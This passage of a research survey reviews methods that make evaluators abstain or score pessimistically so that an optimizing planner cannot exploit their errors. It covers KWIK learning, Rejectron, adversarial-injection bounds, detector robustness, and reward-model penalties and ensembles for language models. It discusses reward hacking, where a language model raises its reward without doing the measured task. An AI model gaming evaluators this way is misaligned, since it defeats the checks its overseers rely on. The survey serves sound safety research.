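The middle column shows that testing only on random noise can mislead. A designer who did so would conclude that the network had learned to recognise nonsense, yet a short search near the same noise raised its confidence to 98.5 percent. Training against the search itself worked much better, though it helped less with altered photographs. It also didn't remove the high confidence far from the data, which Hein and colleagues had proved occurs in this type of network. They could still reach 99.9 percent by multiplying the pixel values of noise images, typically by 45 instead of 8, which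 took the images outside the valid range.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the last problem by adding an extra class that provably outweighs all the original ones far enough from the training data. The evaluator can treat this class as "cannot say". The proof covers only inputs far from the data, so it doesn't rule out false acceptances closer in, like the altered photographs.

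Nguyen and colleagues hoped generative models would do better, because they estimate how common an image is as well as which class it belongs to. An evaluator could then lower its confidence in images that almost never occur. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the idea because generative models could not handle large photographs at the time. By 2018, other researchers had found that generative models could assign high probabilities to images unlike their training images, as Hein and colleagues noted. Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested newer methods, so a planner may be able to find outcomes that are strange to people but common according to the model.

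## Do any guarantees hold when an opponent chooses the cases?

Unlike an experiment, which can only show that one search failed to fool one evaluator, a proof could cover every search. Learning theorists have proved several guarantees of this kind, usually by imagining an opponent who chooses cases to cause mistakes. A guarantee that holds against the worst possible opponent also holds against a planner, which only tries to get a high score. But if some opponent can force an error, a planner won't necessarily run into it.

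### A guarantee for every input

Taylor's conservative classifiers did not cover situations in which a system's decisions affect the cases it gets next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had introduced KWIK learning for such situations. An opponent picks the true concept from a set of hypotheses and then picks the cases one at a time. The learner either answers each case or outputs "I don't know", and it is told the right answer after each "I don't know". It fails if it gives a single wrong answer, and it must keep the number of "I don't know"s below a fixed limit whatever cases the opponent picks.

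If the set of hypotheses H is finite, the unanimity rule meets both demands. After each abstention the learner receives a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so an owner trying to predict fights has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times, even though more than a million different groups could turn up.

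KWIK learning gives the kind of guarantee a planner needs. The opponent can force the learner to abstain but not to err, so a longer search doesn't make a false acceptance more likely. *Reliable prediction*, an article on an alignment wiki, proposes KWIK learning for an AI that predicts human answers where it can do so reliably and gathers more training data where it can't.

### The price of never being wrong

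The limit of |H| − 1 abstentions can be very large. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives the example of a secret code of n binary digits. The right answer is "yes" for that code and "no" for every other. A KWIK learner has to abstain on each new code until it meets the secret one, because any unseen code might be it. With 20 digits, it can abstain 1,048,575 times. A learner that answers "no" until someone corrects it makes one mistake and never abstains.

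In general, a learner allowed k mistakes needs to abstain at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) times. For example, with a million hypotheses and one allowed mistake, the learner abstains if at least 1,000 hypotheses are in the minority and otherwise follows the majority. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and the learner then switches to the unanimity rule, which adds fewer than 1,000 abstentions. Allowing one mistake therefore reduces the limit from 999,999 abstentions to 2,000, and allowing two reduces it to 300.

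Whether a planner's designers can tolerate a mistake by the majority depends on the kind of mistake. In the code example it is a wrong "no", so the planner only misses an opportunity. But the majority can also be wrong in answering "yes", and accepting even one deadly burrito may be unacceptable. Designers could let the evaluator follow the majority when it favours "no" and require unanimity for "yes". This would avoid some abstentions without adding any false acceptances.

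With infinitely many hypotheses, the abstentions may never end. Suppose burritos stay safe up to some unknown age, and the evaluator knows only that 48 hours is safe and 96 hours isn't. The opponent presents a burrito aged 72 hours, and the evaluator abstains. Whichever label that burrito gets, there will still be a range of ages whose safety is unknown, and the opponent can always choose the next case from that range. This is a serious problem for a learner that has to be useful on all cases, but a planner that must avoid doubtful outcomes can serve a burrito aged 48 hours.

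### When the true concept is missing

If the true concept isn't among the hypotheses, the learner's answers "need not be accurate", as Li, Littman and Walsh put it. With a yes-or-no concept, the learner also wouldn't detect the problem, because the sign of it would be that every hypothesis had been ruled out, and that never happens. The learner receives a label only after abstaining, and it abstains only when some surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and others "no", so at least one hypothesis survives whichever label arrives.

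Audits of accepted outcomes, like those that Moya and colleagues proposed, would provide the missing signal. The evaluator accepts an outcome only when all surviving hypotheses do, so a single false acceptance found by an audit refutes them all. The designers would then know that their hypotheses were inadequate, though not which ones to add. Until an audit finds such a case, a planner can keep exploiting any error that all the hypotheses share.

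Some researchers have relaxed the assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that Szita and Szepesvári extended KWIK to numerical predictions without this assumption. The paper also allows for noisy labels.

### Rejectron

The method in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a small share of errors to achieve much better coverage. The learner has labelled examples from an ordinary source, P, and must judge unlabelled test cases from any other source, Q. An opponent who knows the true concept and the learning method may even choose the test cases. The true concept must be the same for P and Q, and the learner sees all the test cases before deciding which to answer.

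Seeing the cases together matters because an opponent who finds one error can repeat it. If a classifier that judges each case separately wrongly accepts a certain burrito, the opponent can submit a million near-copies and it will accept them all. A sudden cluster of near-copies is suspicious even if each one looks normal.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled examples.
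2. Among the hypotheses that agree with h on every labelled example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most remaining test cases.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of all the test cases, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the cases that remain.

Suppose every labelled burrito up to 3 days old was safe, every one aged 5 days or more was unsafe, and h puts the cutoff just below 5 days. Let ε be 5 percent. If 40 of 100 test burritos are 4.5 days old, the hypothesis "safe up to 3 days" fits the labels as well as h does but disagrees with h on 40 percent of the test cases. That is more than ε, so Rejectron abstains on every burrito between the two cutoffs. If only one of the 100 is 4.5 days old, the hypotheses disagree on 1 percent of the cases, which is less than ε, and Rejectron labels that burrito safe.

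The true concept fits all the labelled examples, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. When Rejectron stops, no candidate, including the true concept, disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test cases. This proves that h gives wrong answers on at most that share.

Rejectron also never abstains on a labelled example, so it should rarely abstain on new cases from the same source. With n labelled examples and n test cases, the share of ordinary cases it wrongly rejects is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

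(2d/ε × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For a single age limit, d is 1, because no limit can classify the younger of two burritos as unsafe and the older one as safe. With d = 10, a million labelled examples and δ = 0.001, an error limit of 2 percent keeps wrong rejections to at most about 2.1 percent. Lowering the error limit to 0.1 percent raises the bound on wrong rejections to 42 percent. If the error limit ε is below one in a million, no errors are allowed on the test cases, Rejectron becomes the unanimity rule, and the formula no longer limits abstention.

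Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in general. For some sets of hypotheses, the combined rate of errors and wrong rejections must be at least proportional to √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning from a single source achieves an error rate of about d/n.

### Would Rejectron work for a planner?

The guarantee depends on when the planner searches. If the planner searches inside Rejectron's acceptance region after that region is fixed, its choice comes from a new Q that Rejectron was not run on, and the guarantee no longer applies. Designers could run Rejectron on all of the planner's candidates first. But with a million candidates and ε at 0.1 percent, up to 1,000 may be false acceptances, and the planner may choose one of them, as in the example of the single burrito aged 4.5 days.

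The theorem applies better to a batch of final choices. A restaurant chain could collect the planner's choices for a million separate orders and run Rejectron on all of them before cooking any. At most a share ε of the million would then be false acceptances, however hard the planner had searched for each choice. If the planner used the same trick in many orders, Rejectron would detect it by finding rival hypotheses that disagreed about the trick. The chain would have to run Rejectron again if the planner replaced any rejected choices, and it would have to tolerate a few bad burritos. Rejectron might also reject every choice, leaving the chain with nothing to cook, because the bound on wrong rejections covers only ordinary cases.

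Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified variant of Rejectron on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, then made a test set in which half the images were ordinary and half were barely altered copies of one misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that can abstain, had an error rate of 77 percent on this set, but 0.8 percent on another set in which capitals replaced the copies. The Rejectron variant, which learns to tell test images from training images, kept both errors and wrong rejections low on both sets. These results suggest that judging images one by one is enough to reject unfamiliar capitals but not repeated mistakes.

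The guarantee weakens quickly if no hypothesis is exactly right. If the best hypothesis has an error rate of up to η on both sources, no method can guarantee that the error rate on the test source and the rejection rate on the ordinary source both stay below √(η/8). When η is one in a million, √(η/8) is about 350 in a million.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, report that Klivans and colleagues later studied learners that accept or refuse an entire test set, hoping this would need less computation. Patel and colleagues have since shown that the two problems are equivalent without assumptions about the ordinary source.

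### An opponent who inserts cases into a sequence

A planner often needs a verdict before a batch has accumulated. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies cases that arrive one at a time over T rounds. In each round, the opponent either lets an ordinary case through or inserts one of its own. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but it never finds out whether the opponent inserted the case. A wrong answer always counts as an error, while an abstention counts only if the case was ordinary.

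The unanimity rule makes no mistakes here, and for a single age limit it wrongly abstains at most about 2 log T times. But for a concept with two limits, such as a safe range of temperatures, it can abstain on almost everything. If every case so far has been a "no", some very narrow range always contains the new case and none of the old ones, so at least one hypothesis labels the new case "yes" and the rule abstains.

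Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner risk a mistake when a mistake would provide a lot of information. Their learner is given the distribution of ordinary cases and calculates ρ, the probability that the surviving hypotheses could label k random ordinary cases in every possible way. This measures how much is still undecided. For each new case, the learner calculates what ρ would become if the correct answer were "yes" and if it were "no". If both values are at least 60 percent of the current ρ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value, so a mistake reduces ρ by at least 40 percent. Once ρ is small enough, the learner moves to a smaller k. In total, it makes at most about d² log T mistakes and, on average, no more than 6d wrong abstentions.

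*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, corrects inaccuracies in these proofs, revises the algorithm, and extends the approach to noisy labels for concepts with a single cut-off.

Blanchard and colleagues then proved a stronger result by combining the measures for all values of k into one. For any β above zero, their learner makes at most

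d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

mistakes and, on average, at most 2T/β wrong abstentions. With d = 3, a million rounds and β equal to a million, that means at most 144 mistakes and two wrong abstentions.

The limit on mistakes holds even if the opponent inserts every case and reacts to each verdict. A planner might do both, so this guarantee fits a planner better than Rejectron's does. But the learner has to find out about its mistakes, and the designers have to survive them. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with processors that guess which way a program will branch, where a wrong guess only wastes some computing time, whereas a wrong guess about botulinum could kill people.

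The limit on abstentions is less useful to a planner because it doesn't cover inserted cases. The evaluator could abstain on every invention the planner proposes. Designers could make sure an option remains by adding a few ordinary burritos to the planner's list of candidates.

### When nobody knows what is ordinary

The learners with these strong limits can calculate exact probabilities for ordinary cases. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that a naive way of estimating these probabilities could take a number of samples that grows as a power of T, with an exponent proportional to d. They also proved that a learner that doesn't know the probabilities must do far worse, with mistakes and wrong abstentions that together grow at least in proportion to √T, even for some concepts with d = 1.

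Their proof divides, say, a million rounds into about a thousand blocks of a thousand. Each block looks as if it could come from the ordinary source, but only one actually does, and the learner can't tell which. Abstaining therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of counting as an error. Answering is about as risky, because each block has one hidden "yes" among roughly a thousand possible cases. Either way, the learner can expect hundreds of errors over the million rounds.

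Blum and colleagues showed that an opponent can defeat any learner that can't abstain, for straight boundaries in a plane, by adding correctly labelled training cases. Edelman and Goel gave a learner for the same boundaries that can abstain. Its total errors over T cases grow roughly as T^(2/3), even though it doesn't know the ordinary distribution.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave a guarantee for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension, provided that the opponent fixes its insertions in advance. Under the same condition, Blanchard and colleagues established the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors. Over T rounds, mistakes can grow as T^α if wrong abstentions grow as d × T^(1 − α), for any α from 0 up to but not including 1. With a million rounds and α = 1/4, that is on the order of 32 mistakes and 32,000 ×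 d wrong abstentions. The same limits hold if the learner never sees the label after abstaining, as would happen if a planner dropped every doubtful outcome.

But a planner that adapts to the evaluator chooses its cases as it goes. Against such an opponent, Blanchard and colleagues have comparable results only for certain sets of hypotheses, including straight boundaries in any number of dimensions. If the boundary depends on p properties, their limits include a factor of p⁵, which is 100,000 for ten properties.

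### How much abstention helps against small changes

Much research on fooling neural networks restricts the opponent to small changes, such as altering each pixel of a photograph slightly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that abstention helps less against such changes than one might expect, even though a network would only need to detect that someone had altered the photograph, without recognising what it showed.

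A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies an original image correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε of the original, either classifies it correctly or abstains. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier returns the detector's label if there is one. Otherwise, it searches within distance ε/2 of its input for an image on which the detector doesn't abstain, and returns the detector's label for that image.

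The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered one and therefore within ε of the original, where every answer the detector gives is correct. The search could take an impractical amount of computing, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Similarly, a code for sending messages over a noisy line can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

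Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. One was reported to handle 75 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at a distance of 2.9. If so, a slow classifier could reach 75 percent at 1.45, where the best classifier of the time reached 30 percent. For 12 of the 14, the published results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Either those results amounted to an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or the detectors were weaker than they seemed.

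Tramèr thought the second explanation was more likely. Most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks aimed at the detector itself, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. The argument assumes that extra computing time alone wouldn't produce much more robust classifiers. Tramèr has some evidence for this, such as the finding that more robust classifiers seem to need more data, but no proof. For two methods with mathematically proven robustness, the figures fit the factor of two closely, with 39 percent for a classifier at one distance and 37 percent for a detector at twice that distance.

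Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, objected that this research treats abstention on altered cases as harmless. One detector abstained on only 1.8 percent of unaltered handwritten digits, but for 99.3 percent of them, some change no larger than a twentieth of the permitted size made it abstain. This is a serious fault in a car that has to read speed limits, but it matters less in a planner that can propose another option.

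With two classes, Chen and colleagues' construction also shows where the factor of two comes from. It takes any classifier and makes it abstain on every case within ε/2 of its boundary. To get a wrong answer from a correctly classified case, an opponent must move the case across the boundary and another ε/2 beyond it. An opponent who can move a case by ε in total therefore succeeds only if the case starts within ε/2 of the boundary. If the classifier must also answer correctly after changes of up to 0.2ε, their theorem guarantees less. The best abstention band then gives the same protection as a classifier that is robust at 0.6ε.

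All these results cover only cases close to some original, and a planner doesn't have to stay close to one. Robustness to small changes in a kitchen burrito therefore gives no assurance about a burrito assembled molecule by molecule.

### A trade-off for any abstention region

A classifier can also resist altered cases by keeping its boundary where it is and abstaining in a larger region. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that enlarging this region always lowers the share of altered cases the classifier answers wrongly (the adversarial error) and raises the share of ordinary cases it misclassifies or abstains on (the nominal error).

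Much of the result follows from these definitions. Suppose the region where the classifier declines to answer grows to include 20 of 1,000 ordinary cases that it used to get right, and 50 of 1,000 altered cases that it used to get wrong. The nominal error rises by 2 percentage points and the adversarial error falls by 5, but the classifier is no less accurate on the ordinary cases it still answers. It has given up coverage for robustness, which the paper calls a "trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and a planner can give up a lot of coverage.

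A designer still has to decide where to abstain. For cases that vary along a single dimension, Al Makdah and colleagues derived a condition for the best abstention region. Widening the region slightly at each edge must remove the same amount of adversarial error per unit of nominal error added. Otherwise, the designer could reduce adversarial error without adding nominal error by widening the region at the edge with the better rate and narrowing it elsewhere.

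That calculation requires knowing how the opponent alters cases, and it averages over those cases, while a planner can concentrate on any errors outside the region.

The table compares the assumptions behind each result with the behaviour of a planner.

| Result | What it establishes | What it assumes | What a planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK with the unanimity rule | No wrong answers on any case | The true concept is among the hypotheses, and labels are correct | Exploits any error that all the hypotheses share |
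| Rejectron | At most a share ε of wrong answers in a batch | As for KWIK; the evaluator sees the whole batch before it decides | Often searches after the evaluator has decided, then keeps one outcome |
| Inserted cases, known distribution | A small total number of mistakes, whoever chooses the cases | As for KWIK; exact knowledge of ordinary cases, and a correction after each mistake | May do irreversible harm with the first mistake |
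| Inserted cases, unknown distribution | Mistakes and wrong abstentions that grow more slowly than the number of rounds | As for KWIK; for most sets of hypotheses, an opponent who fixes its cases in advance | Adapts to the evaluator's verdicts |
| Tramèr's reduction | Abstention at most doubles the distance at which an evaluator is robust, if computing time is no obstacle | The opponent stays within a fixed distance of an ordinary case | Can propose outcomes at any distance |
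| Trade-off for abstention regions | A larger region reduces wrong answers on altered cases and costs coverage | A fixed boundary and a given distribution of altered cases | Concentrates on the errors that remain |

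## What happens when language models are optimized against a cautious evaluator?

With language models, researchers can run an optimizer against an evaluator thousands of times and check the highest-scoring answers against known solutions. The evaluators in most of these experiments have no "cannot say" option, so researchers give each answer a pessimistic score, which is its ordinary score lowered in proportion to the evaluator's uncertainty about it. This is a graded form of the penalty on doubtful outcomes. It has slowed or nearly stopped the harm from optimization in several experiments, but it works only if the evaluator's uncertainty is high for the answers it scores wrongly.

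### Reward models and best-of-N

A reward model is a learned evaluator that gives a language model's answer a numerical score. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score. Usually, the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers stand for the prediction that people will prefer the first with probability

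1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If the network scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 88 percent. The network outputs only the score, so an answer people disagree about and an answer unlike anything in the training data can both get the same score as an ordinary good one.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N, in which a language model generates N answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead adjust the language model over many steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-N is the weaker search because it can only choose among answers the language model already gives.

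As N grows, the quality of the chosen answer often rises at first and then falls. A larger sample contains more good answers but also more answers that the reward model overrates, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours those, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The result is reward hacking, which means scoring well with an evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure.

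### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method that penalizes answers that differ from those a language model usually gives. The method lowers the reward when a prediction is bad, reversing an older technique called curiosity, which gives a learning agent extra reward in situations it predicts badly so that it explores them.

A reward model processes an answer x in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Yu and colleagues take the list from one layer, T(x), and train a separate network, the predictor, to produce the same list. They train it only on the language model's own answers, and nobody has to mark these as right or wrong. The predictor's output, P(x), comes close to T(x) for answers of a familiar kind and tends to miss for unfamiliar ones. The squared distance between the two lists serves as the measure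 of uncertainty, so the pessimistic score is

s(x) = r(x) − λ × ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1. An ordinary answer with a reward of 1.0 and a prediction error of 0.2 scores 0.8, and a strange one with a reward of 1.6 and an error of 1.5 scores only 0.1.

Yu and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generate up to 512 answers to each question in three test sets. They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of math word problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains other kinds of reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, first at the best value of N and then at N = 512.

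| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the decline. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty improves steadily as N grows, although their table shows a small fall from the peak. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score still loses 7.5 points. The penalty alone does better there than either of the other methods, even though it does not use the reward model's score for the answer. The reward model was apparently so misleading on these problems that giving it any weight made the results worse.

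The best value of λ therefore depends on how far the reward model can be trusted, which designers may not know for a new kind of task. On GSM8K, final accuracy was not very sensitive to λ. It was about 80 to 81 percent when the penalty had 60 to 100 percent of the weight, and 76 percent when it had 40 percent.

Choosing by the penalty alone selects the most typical-looking of 512 answers. This is about as close as these experiments come to testing a planner that stays well within familiar situations. On BIG-Bench Hard, nearly four in five of the selected answers were wrong, so staying close to a model's usual outputs is safe only to the extent that those outputs are good.

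In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long answer with an arithmetic mistake first out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the final line that the instructions required, and Yu and colleagues think the predictor probably reacted to this. The penalty can therefore remove a wrong answer without detecting the mistake, and a wrong answer in the required format might have kept its place.

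The penalty also depends on which features the predictor learns. When Yu and colleagues trained it to match a random network rather than the reward model, final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent at the same weight. A large predictor that matched the reward model about twice as closely as a small one led to slightly worse choices, perhaps because it also predicted unfamiliar answers well. A designer therefore can't tell how good the penalty is from how well the predictor fits its training data.

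Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting with a linear reward, under strong assumptions. In their experiments, they drew all 512 candidates independently from the language model, without steering the sampling toward answers with high rewards and small penalties. Their results therefore show that the penalty improves the choice among a model's ordinary outputs, but not how well it would work against a search that targets the penalty itself. A planner that could search more freely might find answers that the reward model overrates and the predictor happens to reproduce well, much as Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search found images that fooled three networks at once.

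### Combining several reward models

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) compares three common rules for combining the models' scores. Suppose four of five reward models give answer A an 8 and the fifth gives it a 2, while all five give answer B a 6.

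| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8 | 6 | A |
| Lowest score | 2 | 6 | B |
| Average minus half the variance | 3.2 | 6 | B |

The average lets four enthusiastic models outvote the one that may have noticed a problem. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special or approximate cases of one formula,

pessimistic score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

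They derive the formula by imagining an adversary who can make low rewards more probable but is penalized, in proportion to β, for departing from the ensemble's estimates. The result approaches the average reward as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest reward as β nears zero. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

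The variance rule can be inaccurate when the scores don't follow a bell curve. With β = 1, the full formula gives answer A 3.6, close to the 3.2 in the table. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives 2.8, while the variance rule gives −0.4, lower than any of the five models' scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71 percent with five models.

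Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, with both minus signs removed, that raises the scores of uncertain answers. It would give answer A about 7.8. Uncertainty doesn't require caution by itself, and the reason to prefer the pessimistic formula is the optimizer's curse.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Like a panel of judges, an ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for J evaluators. If each one's errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators is ρ, then

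variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Four evaluators reduce the variance to 25 percent if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 62.5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more evaluators can't reduce the variance below 50 percent.

Disagreement follows a different formula. If the evaluators have no other consistent differences, its expected value is

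σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

As the correlation between the evaluators' errors approaches 1, their disagreement falls to zero, but the error of their average stays as large as a single evaluator's. A penalty on disagreement therefore disappears when all the evaluators make the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the scores can show whether every evaluator has overrated an answer by the same amount. Moya and colleagues found the same limit for the verdicts of a single checker, and in both cases designers need an outside audit.

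The remaining error does more harm when the search covers more candidates. For errors without unusually heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab bound how far the winner of K candidates is overrated, on average, by √(2v log K), where v describes the spread of the error in the evaluators' average score. This excludes any offset shared equally by all candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound by 73 percent. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, replacing one evaluator with an unlimited number lowers the bound by only 29 percent, which is too little to offset that increase.

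Real evaluators seem to share many errors. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. The true figure may be higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all four models.

They also tested every combination of five evaluators on mathematical problems, with up to 32 candidate answers from a very small language model. The average of all five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did. No alternative to the plain average, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, clearly beat it. The test had little power to detect small differences because it used 120 questions, and only about 41 percent of them had any correct candidate.

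*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that averaging rewards reduces reward hacking. If the averaged reward is close to the true one, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. The proof measures closeness on the language model's outputs before training. Errors on outputs that the model rarely produced therefore add little to the measured distance, but a strong planner may search for those outputs.

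*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that averaging evaluators' scores can fail. In one experiment, a language model was rewarded according to the average probability that four evaluators assigned to its solutions being correct. One evaluator was the model itself, and the other three came from different developers. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then declined while the average reward continued to rise. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the optimizer still found errors that raised the average.

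### Building the penalty into training

When developers add a penalty to training, the language model can adapt to it. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to give each answer a bell curve with average μ and spread σ instead of a single score. They measure an answer's uncertainty u by how much its curve overlaps those of other recent answers, and use μ − λu as the language model's reward.

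With an ordinary reward model, the language model's win rate against other answers peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the penalty, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher before it also declined. Sun and colleagues found that an ensemble of five ordinary reward models was about as uncertain on familiar conversations as on legal questions and on Chinese and Japanese text, while their own measure of uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar material.

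Because their measure relies on overlap, it treats an answer that suddenly scores far above all recent ones as almost certain and gives it almost no penalty, although such a jump is a good reason for suspicion. If all the spreads are 1, two answers whose averages differ by 1 point have an overlap of 0.88, but a difference of 6 points reduces it to 0.01. The measure also can't detect consistent mistakes in the training data. When Sun and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the human preferences, uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, so a reward model that learned mostly reversed preferences was confident in them.

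In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into a description that keeps only what helps to predict human preferences. In tests with 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model had descriptions far from those of the language model's usual answers. Miao and colleagues penalize that distance during training, and show that this is equivalent to optimizing a pessimistic reward. They also track the share of outliers, so that developers can stop training when it rises.

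The compression may discard information that matters later. For example, if none of the rated burritos contained ricin, it may discard whether a burrito contains ricin. It would then place a poisoned burrito among the ordinary ones.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the evaluator, a reward model, against the search that uses it. At each step, they select whichever of several answers the current reward model scores highest. They then train the model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer while still predicting the human preferences in its data. An answer can keep a high score only if lowering it would make the model fit those preferences worse. This resembles Yudkowsky's conservative concepts, which include only what the examples support.

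On a standard summarization task, best-of-N with the new reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2 percent of the time, up from 32.0 percent. Xu and colleagues then used the reward model in full training, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model. The language model drifted far but still matched or beat several leading methods. This result is more relevant to a planner than the best-of-N result, because the language model was free to optimize the pessimistic score instead of only supplying ordinary samples to choose from. But the reward model was trained only against best-of-N from one fixed language model, and the theoretical guarantee only makes comparisons with strategies whose answers the human data cover.

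Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that both DPO and ordinary RLHF treat their estimate of the reward as exact. Both methods therefore favour an answer whose estimated reward is slightly higher than another's, even if that estimate is much less certain. The paper develops a pessimistic version of DPO that doesn't require knowledge of how the answers in the training data were produced.

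All such methods work only if the evaluator's errors show up as uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this as an explicit assumption: the average size of the reward's error is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If an evaluator confidently accepts a poisonous burrito, the assumption is false and the method discounts the reward too little. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial human feedback, but Singha did not test it on language models.

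### Can early caution make reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained a language model using DPO with three settings of β, which controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against three reward models and measured how far the growth in reward exceeded the growth in accuracy on GSM8K. The total excess was 31 at the lowest β, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest.

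This is weak evidence. Three results fall by chance into increasing order one time in six. A higher β also meant a tighter limit in the second stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.

The measure is unstable because it divides reward and accuracy by their starting values. In the least cautious run, it reached about −3 million. This could happen if no answers were correct in the first test, because the calculation would then divide later accuracy by almost zero. The total includes only positive gaps, so it excludes this value.

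The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves it more exposed to errors in the reward models. But entropy, their measure of variety, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and it rose slightly when they trained the most cautious version further. In their appendix, they derive that entropy increases with β, the opposite of their proposition. The experiment also provides little evidence about pessimistic scores, because β penalizes distance from the original model whether or not the evaluator is uncertain.

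### How twelve verdicts can remove a category

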